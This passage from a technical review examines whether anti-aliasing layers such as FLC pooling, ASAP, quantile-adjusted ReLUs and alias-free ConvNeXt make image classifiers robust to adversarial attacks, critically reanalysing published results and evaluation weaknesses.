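FLC pooling prevents aliasing at the strides, but it barely made naturally trained networks harder to attack. The ReLU and the maximum in max pooling also cause aliasing. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba modified these too, and in December 2022 they reported large gains in robustness without adversarial training. They wanted the defence to come entirely from fixed architectural changes derived from the sampling theorem.

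### A picture hidden in a checkerboard

Their toy attack from the first section works as follows. The image-gradient filter has weights 1 and −1 along the rows, and the stride keeps every second row and column. The attacker picks any target picture $t$ and multiplies it by a faint checkerboard:

$$a[n,m]=\epsilon\,(-1)^{n+m}\,t[n,m].$$

Neighbouring values of $a$ have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds up their sizes:

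$$a[n,m]-a[n,m+1]=\epsilon\,(-1)^{n+m}\bigl(t[n,m]+t[n,m+1]\bigr)\approx 2\epsilon\,(-1)^{n+m}\,t[n,m].$$

The stride keeps only positions where $n$ and $m$ are even, and the sign there is always $+1$, so the output contains the target picture at strength $2\epsilon$. At a budget of $16/255$, a white area of the target adds $32/255$ to an output that is close to zero wherever the original image is smooth. In the attacked image, the same picture appears only as a fine checkerboard. A low-pass filter between the convolution and the stride would remove almost all of the checkerboard.

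The toy system has one linear layer and a hand-designed attack pattern. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba observe that attacks on real networks are also invisible and drastically change feature maps. They conclude only that these attacks plausibly exploit aliasing.

### Why activations create new frequencies

A convolution without a stride can strengthen or weaken a wave but cannot change its frequency. A non-linear function can, even if it treats each value separately. The simplest case is squaring, since

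$$\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos 2\theta.$$

The square of a wave contains a wave of twice the frequency. In general, applying a polynomial of degree $d$ to a signal can multiply its highest frequency by up to $d$.

If the feature map is too coarse to represent the new frequency, that frequency aliases immediately, even without downsampling. For example, the square of a wave with three cycles across eight samples should contain a wave of six cycles, but eight samples can represent at most four. The squared samples are 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, which form a wave of two cycles instead. A filter before the next stride cannot remove this false wave, because its frequency is low enough to pass through.

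The ReLU is worse than a polynomial because its corner creates frequencies with no upper limit. *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers* proposed an alternative in 2021, the anti-aliasing ReLU, which levels off smoothly at large values. But it is identical to the ReLU below a threshold, so it keeps the corner at zero.

### Computing the ReLU on a finer grid

The standard remedy comes from image generation. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that learn to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. ("Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to attacks.) In the generated videos, details such as hair stuck to fixed pixel positions while the face moved. Karras and colleagues traced this to aliasing from upsampling filters and activations, and found that the network learned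 to amplify even the faintest aliasing.

They double the resolution of the feature map, apply the activation, remove the high frequencies with a low-pass filter, and return to the original resolution. They measured how closely the output's shift matched the input's, in decibels (higher is better). The score was 40.0 without the temporary upsampling, 66.7 with doubling and 74.2 with quadrupling, but quadrupling took 2.3 times as long as doubling.

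Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba derive how much upsampling an activation needs. Suppose the network enlarges a map by a factor $U$ in each direction and blurs it so that only the lowest $1/L$ of its original frequency range remains. The fastest wave left then has $1/(UL)$ of the Nyquist frequency of the enlarged map. A polynomial of degree $d$ raises this to at most $d/(UL)$, so nothing folds if

$$UL\ge d.$$

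To apply this rule to the ReLU, they approximate it by a polynomial of degree four:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t)\approx\frac t2-\frac{t^4-18t^2-9}{24\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, the mean squared error is below 1%. They prove that the aliasing error is at most twice the error of the polynomial approximation, so the product $UL$ should be at least 4. They set $U$ to 2 to save memory, which leaves a blur with $L=2$. By this rule, each activation loses the upper half of the frequencies in each direction before the ReLU.

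The approximation is accurate only when inputs stay in the usual range. At $t=3$ the polynomial gives 3.00, which is almost exact, but at $t=5$ it gives −0.26 instead of 5. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba justify assuming a normal distribution by pointing out that modern networks place batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values to mean 0 and variance 1, directly before the activation. But rescaling does not make the distribution normal, and an attacker can push values outside the usual range. They also warn that if an attacker fills the map with high frequencies, a small aliasing error can still be large compared with the true low-frequency signal, and they conclude that blurring is not enough.

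### The quantile-adjusted ReLU

Their second modification treats the ReLU as a kind of sampling that keeps positive values and discards negative ones. If it discards fewer values, it should distort the map less. The quantile-adjusted ReLU therefore shifts the map upwards before applying the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{QReLU}_q(Z)=\max\bigl(Z+\max(-Z_q,0),\,0\bigr).$$

Here $Z_q$ is the value below which a fraction $q$ of the map's entries lie, calculated separately for each channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba use $q=0.4$. If 40% of the entries lie below −0.25, the function adds 0.25 to every entry, so the remaining 60% pass through the ReLU. If $Z_q$ is positive, the function adds nothing.

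It is less clear that the adjusted ReLU reduces what an attacker can do with high frequencies. A plain ReLU gives a ripple between $+a$ and $-a$ an average of $a/2$. The quantile of such a map is $-a$, so the adjusted ReLU adds $a$ everywhere and outputs $2a$ and 0. This preserves the ripple but gives it an average of $a$, twice that of the plain ReLU. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the increase is smaller, from $0.40\sigma$ to $0.54\sigma$. In both cases, the adjusted ReLU converts more of the fine pattern into a uniform shift than the plain ReLU does.

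### Two blurs around max pooling

No polynomial of low degree approximates a maximum well, so the rule for activations does not help with max pooling. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba instead use a rough argument about sampling. Max pooling over windows of $K$ by $K$ values keeps one value per window, so on average it samples every $K$-th position in each direction. They therefore blur the map before the maximum as strongly as they would before a stride of $K$. A second blur follows the maximum and precedes the stride:

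$$\mathrm{AAPool}_K=\mathrm{Blur}_{1/(2K),\,\text{stride }K}\circ\mathrm{Pool}_{\text{stride }1}\circ\mathrm{Blur}_{1/(2K)}.$$

The operations apply from right to left, and $1/(2K)$ is the highest frequency, in cycles per sample, that each blur should let through. Zhang's MaxBlurPool has only the second blur. Strided convolutions get a blur between the convolution and the stride.

All these blurs are Kaiser filters, which approximate the ideal low-pass filter, with at most seven weights. They let some high frequencies through, so the modified networks still alias, though less than ordinary ones.

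### What anti-aliasing gains without adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba trained VGG-11 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a data set of 64-by-64 images. They attacked the networks with FGSM and 20-step PGD under $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets of 2, 4 and 8. "Initial blur" is Zhang's Bin-5 filter applied once to the input image, as a simple baseline. Adversarial training used PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget, on batches that were half clean and half attacked, and its combination with anti-aliasing modified only the first two of five blocks. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the accuracies in percent were:

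| Network | Clean | PGD $L_\infty$, 2 | 4 | 8 | PGD $L_2$, 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.63 | 11.73 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 8.88 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Initial blur | 90.80 | 29.66 | 3.97 | 0.03 | 30.49 | 4.83 | 0.11 |
| Anti-aliased | 87.44 | 61.67 | 25.71 | 5.65 | 67.38 | 37.23 | 14.43 |
| Adversarial training | 83.58 | 74.66 | 63.85 | 42.08 | 69.07 | 50.96 | 22.28 |
| Adversarial training, anti-aliased | 82.95 | 74.20 | 62.63 | 39.50 | 74.64 | 62.73 | 38.29 |

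At an $L_\infty$ budget of 2 (evidently in units of 1/255), anti-aliasing raises accuracy under attack by 50 points and lowers clean accuracy by six. At the usual budget of 8, accuracy is only 5.65%, compared with 42.08% for adversarial training. Anti-aliasing alone therefore protects mainly against weak attacks. A naturally trained network with FLC pooling had gained only about three points at a budget of 1/255. If the gains here are real, most of them must come from the activations or from something other than aliasing.

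The paper does not state the unit of its $L_2$ budgets, and neither obvious reading fits the results. If a budget of 8 meant an $L_2$ norm of 8 for pixel values between 0 and 1, it would be 16 times the usual 0.5, and 38% accuracy would be surprisingly high. If it meant 8/255, the change would be too small to cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 84% to 22%. The $L_2$ columns can be used to rank these networks against each other but not against networks from other papers.

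On TinyImageNet, anti-aliasing lowered clean accuracy much further. ResNet-50 fell from 66.61% to 48.53% and VGG-11 from 54.97% to 39.52%. ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2 rose from 4.04% to 21.83%. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better on both measures, with 55.57% clean accuracy and 45.41% under the same attack.

Anti-aliasing usually added 10–30% to the training time, although it added 60% for ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, whereas adversarial training usually added 200–300%.

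### What it adds to adversarial training

The combination looks best against $L_2$ attacks, which the networks had not seen in training. At a budget of 8, ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 22.28% to 38.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.29% to 47.10% on TinyImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba take this to mean that anti-aliasing helps adversarial training carry over to a different kind of perturbation.

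Against $L_\infty$ attacks, anti-aliasing makes networks slightly less robust at larger budgets. At a budget of 8, accuracy falls by 1.0 to 3.3 points in all four combinations of network and data set. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba call the $L_\infty$ results statistically equal, but the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error of an accuracy near 40% is about half a point. The fall from 42.08% to 39.50% is larger than that, though it could still reflect chance differences between training runs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba suggest that the network trained without anti-aliasing overfits to the $L_\infty$ attack used in its training.

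### Which blocks and which modification matter

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba modified only the first $k$ of the five blocks, for every $k$ from 0 to 5, to find out where anti-aliasing matters. Each additional block added less robustness at a budget of 2, and the best result always came from modifying four blocks or fewer. Modifying two or three was almost enough in every case except ResNet-50 under PGD on TinyImageNet. They suggest that later feature maps are so small that anti-aliasing only muddles the signal.

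This pattern fits the aliasing explanation, since early maps are large and contain the most fine detail. It also fits a simpler explanation, that early blurs remove an attacker's high-frequency noise before the network can use it. The initial blur partly tests the simpler explanation. On CIFAR-10, it raises ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 11.73% to 29.66% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 2, more than a third of the full gain, but it makes almost no difference on TinyImageNet.

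A second experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the blurs and the quantile adjustment separately. For VGG-11, the blurs alone did about as well as both together. For ResNet-50, the blurs alone did much worse than both together, although the quantile adjustment alone gained little. The jump to 61.67% thus depends heavily on the quantile adjustment, which has the weakest basis in sampling theory.

### Could the attacks have failed for another reason?

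Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not use AutoAttack. They argue that gradient masking is not a concern because their layers are differentiable and behave the same in training and testing, and because the networks could not have trained properly with masked gradients. But training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, while an attacker uses the gradient with respect to the image, which can vanish even in a network that trains well. This happened in the overconfident CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein broke.

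The same group later measured this in undefended networks. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255. Accuracy fell to 0.25% under ten-step PGD and to zero under AutoAttack. The average size of the image gradient was 0.03 on the images where PGD failed, compared with 3,021 where it succeeded. PGD failed because it had almost no gradient to follow, even though the network had only ordinary layers.

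A few such images could account for much of the 5.65% at a budget of 8, but hardly for 61.67% at a budget of 2. Other results also suggest that the attacks were weak. FGSM with an $L_2$ budget of 8 left the anti-aliased ResNet-50 at 64.46% on CIFAR-10, and PGD cut this to 14.43%. On TinyImageNet, the ResNet-50 with adversarial training and anti-aliasing scored 57.01% on clean images and 47.10% under $L_2$ PGD at a budget of 8. On the project page, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe the combined model as almost impervious to $L_2$ attacks. But such a small drop could mean that the budgets were small for images of this size, or that the attack stopped working. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba left the remaining attack settings at the software's defaults. If these included a fixed step size, PGD may not have fully used the larger budgets.

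Several tests could rule out gradient masking. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, cited in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes attacks adapted to the defence, attacks of different kinds, and proof that the attacks have converged. PGD with exact gradients partly meets the first requirement. FGSM and PGD both follow the loss gradient, so they are not very diverse, and the defence paper includes no runs with more steps or restarts to show convergence. AutoAttack would help with all three requirements, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses its gradient-free Square Attack for the same reason. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked on their own networks in 2024.

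No one seems to have re-evaluated the 2022 anti-aliased networks with AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used AutoAttack for all their main results in 2024, but they did not test those networks.

### What else changed besides aliasing

Even if the robustness is real, aliasing may not explain it, because neither change affects only aliasing. The blurs also discard high frequencies that would not have aliased, and the quantile adjustment clips fewer values, which makes each layer more nearly linear. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba did not measure how much aliasing remained in the modified networks. Comparing the remaining aliasing with the robustness of each variant would have tested the explanation directly.

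Smaller gradients are another candidate. In the 2024 paper, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, on only clean ImageNet images, with a penalty for large image gradients. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0.00% for natural training. A defence can therefore resist AutoAttack without using adversarial examples or targeting aliasing.

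The penalty's effectiveness depended on smooth activations. A ResNet-50 reached 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack with ReLU and 30.00% with GELU, a similar but smooth function. Like ReLU, GELU creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so reduced aliasing is unlikely to explain the difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute it to the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero, which makes the penalty hard to minimise. The blurs of 2022 may also have helped by smoothing the network's response. A comparison of gradient sizes could have tested this.

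The results support the claim that a set of changes designed to reduce aliasing makes naturally trained networks harder to fool with weak attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba go too far when they conclude on the project page that any successful defence must include anti-aliasing, because adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary strides and ReLUs are far more robust than the pair's anti-aliased network, which had no adversarial training.

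### Exact versions with polynomial activations

A cleaner experiment would use a network with no aliasing at all. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, built one by replacing the activations with polynomials. They started from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and gave each channel the activation

$$a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2,$$

with coefficients that training adjusts. At each downsampling step, they set the high frequencies to zero in the Fourier transform, including the entry at the new Nyquist frequency that FLC pooling keeps on one side. They also replaced a normalisation layer that rescales each pixel separately, because this too creates new frequencies.

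Their rule for upsampling is more economical than $UL\ge d$. New frequencies may fold on the enlarged map as long as they land in the range that the next low-pass filter removes. After upsampling by $U$, the input reaches $1/U$ of the Nyquist frequency and the polynomial's output reaches $d/U$. Anything above 1 folds back to no lower than $2-d/U$. The filter keeps frequencies up to $1/U$, so the output stays clean if $2-d/U\ge 1/U$, or

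$$U\ge\frac{d+1}{2}.$$

For a polynomial of degree four, this gives 2.5 instead of 4 when there is no extra blur. For degree two, it gives 1.5.

The network is exactly invariant to circular shifts, even by fractions of a pixel. Michaeli and colleagues tested it against an adversary who tries a whole grid of shifts and wins if any of them causes a mistake. The ImageNet accuracies, in percent, were:

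| Network | No shift | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12 | 76.63 | 73.65 |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.11 | 82.11 | 79.68 |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 81.04 | 81.04 | 81.04 |

Michaeli and colleagues call this robustness certified, and it holds against any attacker who can only shift the image in this way, even one who knows the network. The guarantee does not cover shifts that push part of the picture out of the frame, although the alias-free network also did best on those when they were larger than one pixel. Nor does it cover changes to pixel values, and Michaeli and colleagues did not test the network with FGSM, PGD or AutoAttack.

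Attacking this network and an ordinary ConvNeXt with AutoAttack would test the aliasing hypothesis without leaky filters or quantiles. A poor result would still not rule out aliasing as a cause of vulnerability, because a quadratic activation grows much faster than a ReLU for large inputs and could introduce a new weakness. Singla and colleagues had shown that shift invariance can itself reduce robustness. The experiment would also take a lot of compute. Training the alias-free network took 418 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 84 for the ordinary one, and adversarial training would multiply both times.

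## 2023 to 2025: ringing, a smoother cut, and repeated tests

FLC pooling prevents aliasing by cutting off the spectrum sharply, but the cut leaves ripples beside every edge in the smaller map. Grabinski and colleagues noticed these ripples around a zebra's head in a photograph they had downsampled several times. In 2023 they proposed a variant with a smoother cut, called aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP). They also ran their CIFAR-10 experiments with several random seeds, which showed how much a single run's result can depend on chance.

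### Ripples beside an edge

A sharp edge contains fast and slow waves. The fast waves make it steep and cancel the ripples that the slow waves leave on both sides. A layer that removes the fast waves leaves those ripples behind, an effect called ringing or the Gibbs phenomenon. Keeping more of the fast waves makes the ripples narrower but not lower, and the highest one still overshoots by about 9% of the jump.

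Take a row of 16 values, eight ones followed by eight zeros, that wraps around at its ends. Apart from its average of $\tfrac12$, it contains waves of one, three, five and seven cycles. FLC pooling keeps the waves of one and three cycles, so its eight output values are

$$y[m]=\frac12+\frac18\sum_{k=1,3}w_k\Bigl[\cos\frac{\pi km}{4}+\cot\frac{\pi k}{16}\,\sin\frac{\pi km}{4}\Bigr],$$

with both weights $w_k$ equal to 1. The table compares them with the output of a bare stride, of ASAP, and of a narrower window that the next subsection explains.

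| Output position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare stride | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLC pooling | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| ASAP | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Narrower window | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The bare stride looks best here, because the fast waves fold onto the slow ones with exactly the strength needed to keep the edge sharp. But it handles shifts unevenly. Shifting the row by one position moves the strided edge by a whole output value, and the next shift does not move it at all. FLC pooling follows each shift smoothly, but it turns a row of zeros and ones into one with values above 1 and below 0. This ringing builds up over several layers of a network. In a test picture of a heart, Grabinski and colleagues found clear ripples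 along the outline after halving the resolution four times.

### How much the Hamming window softens the cut

ASAP adds one step to FLC pooling. Before the crop, it multiplies the centred spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth hump that signal engineers use to avoid abrupt cut-offs. Along one axis, the window is

$$H(n)=\alpha-(1-\alpha)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{N},\qquad \alpha=\frac{25}{46},$$

where $n$ runs across the $N$ entries of the spectrum. In two dimensions, the layer multiplies one such window for the rows by one for the columns. The window equals 1 at frequency zero, in the centre, and falls to 0.09 at the ends. But the crop keeps only the entries from $N/4$ to $3N/4$. The cosine is zero at both of those points, so the window's value at the cut is $\alpha$, or about 0.54. The spectrum therefore drops from 0.54 to 0 instead of from 1 to 0, and more than half of the jump remains.

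The window has a simple meaning in space. If $w$ is again the angle by which a wave advances per sample, the window multiplies the wave by

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\cos w.$$

ASAP's window is equivalent to a circular blur with weights 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, so ASAP amounts to a small blur followed by FLC pooling. The window multiplies frequency $w$ by $0.54+0.46\cos w$, which is nearly the same as the $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos w$ of Zhang's three-weight blur. It is only three weights long in space, although Grabinski and colleagues argue that it prevents artefacts because it is infinite and periodic there. The endless ripples come from the crop, which ASAP keeps. At odd distances of three or more from the centre, the combined filter's weights are 54% of FLC pooling's and decay just as slowly.

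In the table, the largest overshoot falls from 0.08 to 0.05, but ASAP also weakens the signal. In the eight-sample example from the first section, it reduces the slow wave from 1 to 0.87, although the smaller row could have kept it at full strength. ASAP makes little difference to an attacker in that example. A perturbation within a budget of $\epsilon$ could move one output value by $1.21\epsilon$ with FLC pooling and by $1.16\epsilon$ with ASAP.

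A window that spanned only the kept half of the spectrum would fall to 0.09 at the cut and remove nearly all the ringing. It would also spread the edge over more positions, as the last row of the table shows. Any smoother cut has to weaken frequencies that would not have aliased.

Grabinski and colleagues' published code takes the square root of the two-dimensional window, so it softens the cut less than the formula does. Along each axis, the value at the cut is about 0.73, and the overshoot in the example is 0.06. The square root of Zhang's factor is $\cos(w/2)$, the factor for averaging two neighbours, so the code's window smooths about as much as average pooling. If the experiments used this code, their results are for the weaker window.

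The idea of using a Hamming window came from Tomen and van Gemert (2021), who addressed the reverse problem in *Spectral Leakage and Rethinking the Kernel Size in CNNs*. A small filter ends abruptly in space, which causes ripples in its frequency response, so they multiplied the filter's weights by the window. ASAP applies the window to the spectrum instead.

### Why the heart drifted

After several rounds of pooling, the heart also moved slightly to the right. Grabinski and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability in the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which their software computes along one direction and then the other. They swap rows and columns before every other transform so that the order alternates, and they report that the heart then stays in the centre.

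Rounding seems an unlikely cause. In exact arithmetic the order of the two directions makes no difference, and single-precision rounding errors are around one part in ten million, far too small to move a shape visibly. The sampling grid is a more likely cause. When the layer halves a row of $N$ values, it has the same half-pixel offset as a stride that keeps the even positions, so the picture appears too far right in the smaller map. After four halvings, the offset is almost half a pixel of the smallest map. But the offset is the same in both directions, so swapping rows and columns would not remove it, and the offset does not explain the success that the paper reports.

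The published code offers another fix, used by default in the ResNet file, which adds one row and one column of zeros before the transform. The $N/2$ outputs then lie $2+2/N$ positions apart instead of 2, which spreads them almost evenly over the map and leaves their centre only $1/N$ of a pixel off. This would correct a drift caused by the grid. Another version in the code adds much more padding, which keeps opposite edges of the map from mixing when the Fourier transform wraps it around.

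### FGSM training with three seeds

Grabinski and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, using three random seeds for each kind of downsampling. Training lasted 300 epochs. The accuracies are means and standard deviations in percent:

| Network | Downsampling | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 78.85 ± 1.74 | 34.49 ± 2.68 | 21.14 ± 14.88 |
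| | FLC pooling | 79.77 ± 0.49 | 34.37 ± 1.07 | 32.23 ± 0.68 |
| | ASAP | 79.59 ± 0.64 | 35.13 ± 0.75 | 32.65 ± 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Standard | 79.42 ± 0.34 | 39.18 ± 7.15 | 23.36 ± 16.35 |
| | FLC pooling | 82.94 ± 0.89 | 39.23 ± 0.32 | 29.69 ± 11.81 |
| | ASAP | 83.63 ± 0.14 | 39.67 ± 0.28 | 37.62 ± 0.24 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 77.92 ± 0.19 | 31.74 ± 0.56 | 32.52 ± 0.35 |
| | FLC pooling | 79.99 ± 0.09 | 36.39 ± 0.74 | 33.15 ± 0.19 |
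| | ASAP | 79.91 ± 0.17 | 36.25 ± 0.20 | 33.20 ± 0.14 |

The large standard deviations come from runs that ended very differently. For the standard ResNet-18, two runs at about 31.7% and one at almost zero would give the reported mean of 21.1 and standard deviation of 14.9. Similarly, the figures for the standard Wide-ResNet fit two runs at about 35% and one that collapsed, and those for FLC pooling on the Wide-ResNet fit two runs at about 38% and one at about 13%. The paper does not list the individual runs, but no other split into two similar runs and one outlier fits as naturally.

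So FLC pooling does not always protect a network, even at the 8/255 budget where it had worked before. One of its nine runs seems to have lost two thirds of its robustness. None of the nine ASAP runs did, but that is weak evidence that the smoother cut helps. If each Wide-ResNet run had a one-in-three chance of failing regardless of the layer used, three runs would still all succeed 30% of the time.

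The runs in which FGSM training succeeded allow a fairer comparison of the layers. ResNet-18 reaches about 31.7% accuracy under PGD with standard downsampling, 32.2% with FLC pooling and 32.7% with ASAP. The Wide-ResNet reaches about 35%, 38% and 37.6%. In these runs, removing aliasing adds between half a point and three points of accuracy, and smoothing the cut adds almost nothing more.

The PGD setting also seems weak, because the standard PreActResNet-18 is slightly more accurate under PGD than under FGSM. The comparison has no AutoAttack results that could check this.

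### Why the standard PreActResNet-18 survived

In the 2022 experiments, the standard PreActResNet-18 collapsed to 0.16% accuracy under PGD, but in 2023 none of its three runs collapsed. The networks with BlurPool and the adaptive blur had also collapsed in 2022, so the training recipe is a more likely explanation than luck in a single network.

Differences between the training recipes could matter. The 2023 runs used batches of 512 images, so 300 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images amount to about 29,000 weight updates, compared with about 117,000 for batches of 128, a common size for this data set. In Grabinski's dissertation, this architecture had collapsed only after about 180 epochs, so a schedule with fewer updates could easily end before the collapse. The paper also describes its training as "simple FGSM" without giving the step size or specifying whether the attack began from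 a random point, both of which Wong and colleagues had shown to affect the collapse.

The results for FLC pooling suggest that the 2023 networks were trained less far. On PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 84.81% in 2022 to 79.99%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 38.41% to 33.15%. A weaker training recipe can explain this drop of about five points on both measures, but a collapse cannot, because FLC pooling did not collapse in either year. Under a weaker recipe, the standard network has less opportunity to overfit to FGSM, and the advantage of anti-aliasing shrinks from 38 points to less than one.

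### Native robustness on CIFAR-10

For networks without adversarial training, Grabinski and colleagues used five seeds per architecture. They attacked the networks with APGD and also measured accuracy on images with common corruptions. Accuracies are in percent:

| Network | APGD, standard | APGD, FLC | APGD, ASAP | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, FLC | Corrupted, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
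| ResNet-18 | 72.49 ± 0.67 | 74.17 ± 0.60 | 75.06 ± 0.76 | 76.93 | 78.59 | 78.68 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69.36 ± 1.20 | 66.30 ± 0.87 | 71.24 ± 1.86 | 77.08 | 79.33 | 79.90 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 68.75 ± 0.54 | 65.95 ± 1.97 | 67.98 ± 0.90 | 75.67 | 78.34 | 78.91 |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.55 ± 0.59 | 77.65 ± 0.53 | 78.24 ± 0.44 | 71.33 | 71.43 | 71.57 |

Both layers improved accuracy on corrupted images in all four architectures, by up to three points. Results under attack were mixed. FLC pooling removes the aliasing at every stride, but it made the Wide-ResNet and PreActResNet-18 about three points less accurate under APGD. ASAP recovered all of the loss in one and most of it in the other. If aliasing at the strides were the main weakness of naturally trained networks, removing it should not make any of them easier to attack.

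The attack must also have been very mild. The paper gives no perturbation budget for this experiment, but a naturally trained PreActResNet-18 kept 68.75% accuracy under APGD, which is usually stronger than PGD. In the group's 2022 tests, the same kind of network kept only 7.15% under PGD at 1/255. These results don't show how the networks would perform at 8/255.

### ImageNet: what a gap between FGSM and APGD means

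On ImageNet, the same group trained one network for each combination of architecture and layer, because training more would have taken too much computation. For the standard networks, they used weights from the PyTorch library. The attacks had an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255. The table compares standard downsampling with ASAP, again in percent. FLC pooling was within 1.4 points of ASAP on every measure.

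| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, ASAP | FGSM, standard | FGSM, ASAP | APGD, standard | APGD, ASAP | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.56 | 69.53 | 21.20 | 36.44 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 34.37 | 40.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.85 | 77.12 | 36.00 | 57.72 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 40.80 | 50.76 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.25 | 78.11 | 38.66 | 59.56 | 0.04 | 1.32 | 46.09 | 53.13 |
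| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 78.29 | 79.68 | 37.74 | 53.43 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 45.23 | 48.99 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.36 | 66.83 | 14.29 | 25.58 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 34.13 | 35.10 |

The ResNet-50 with ASAP withstands FGSM on 57.72% of the images but APGD on only 0.67%. On about 57% of the images, then, an adversarial example exists within the budget, but FGSM's single full-size step misses it. Since FGSM is the best possible attack only where the loss is linear, this gap measures how badly one gradient predicts the loss a short distance away. ASAP widened the gap by 21 points but raised accuracy under APGD by only 0.6 points. Catastrophic overfitting in adversarial training produces the same pattern, although these networks were not trained on adversarial examples.

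The pooling layer's position may make FGSM weaker still. In the published ResNet code, ASAP shrinks the image to half its size before the first learned filter, which removes the high-frequency part of a perturbation. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient value, which turns a smooth pattern into a blocky one with sharp edges, and the layer removes some of that sharp detail. An attack with many steps can correct for this loss.

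APGD leaves so little accuracy at 1/255 that the results can't be used to rank the layers. In a validation set of 50,000 images, the ResNet-50's gain from 0.07% to 0.67% amounts to about 300 images. Tests at smaller budgets, where the standard network still classifies half of the images correctly, would show whether the alias-free networks need larger changes to an image before they fail.

The gains on corrupted images are more useful in practice because they don't depend on what an attacker does. They range from one point for MobileNetV2, which also loses 4.5 points of clean accuracy, to ten points for ResNet-50. Zhang's blur had lowered ResNet-50's average error on corrupted ImageNet images by only 2.5 points. Some of the larger gain may come from training, because the networks with FLC pooling and ASAP were trained with the recipes of each architecture's designers, while the standard networks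 were pretrained. Replacing ResNet's max pooling with the new layers also removes a non-linear step.

### Exact cut or small blur?

*Fix your downsampling ASAP!* also compares the layers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The aliasing measure is 0.26 for max pooling, 0.17 for a bare stride and zero for the two frequency-based layers, FLC pooling and ASAP. ASAP's zero means only that no frequencies fold. It cannot come from the measure's formula, which compares a map with its sharply cropped version and would count the window's attenuation as a difference. The paper also claims that ASAP preserves the image's power spectrum better than FLC pooling. ASAP scores 185, FLC pooling 240 and max pooling 174, where lower is better. The standard deviations for ASAP and FLC pooling are 27,424 and 29,978, so the difference between their scores does not support the claim.

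*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) gives a more thoroughly repeated comparison of an exact cut and a small blur, although it concerns explanations, not attacks. B-cos networks produce a map of how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and strided convolutions leave a grid pattern on these maps. Arya and colleagues replaced the strided convolutions in a ResNet-50 with ASAP or BlurPool and trained each version 15 times, using three seeds and five splits of the data. On X-rays with possible pneumonia, the overlap between the highlighted area and boxes drawn by experts rose from 4.7% to 9.6% with ASAP and to 10.6% with BlurPool. The difference between the two layers is well within the variation across runs.

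On a data set with 14 kinds of findings, both layers again roughly doubled the overlap, but the mean average precision of the diagnoses fell from 53.5% to about 48%. For these maps, removing all aliasing brought no further benefit over reducing it. It had helped in FGSM training in 2022, when networks with BlurPool collapsed and those with FLC pooling did not.

### More cautious claims by 2025

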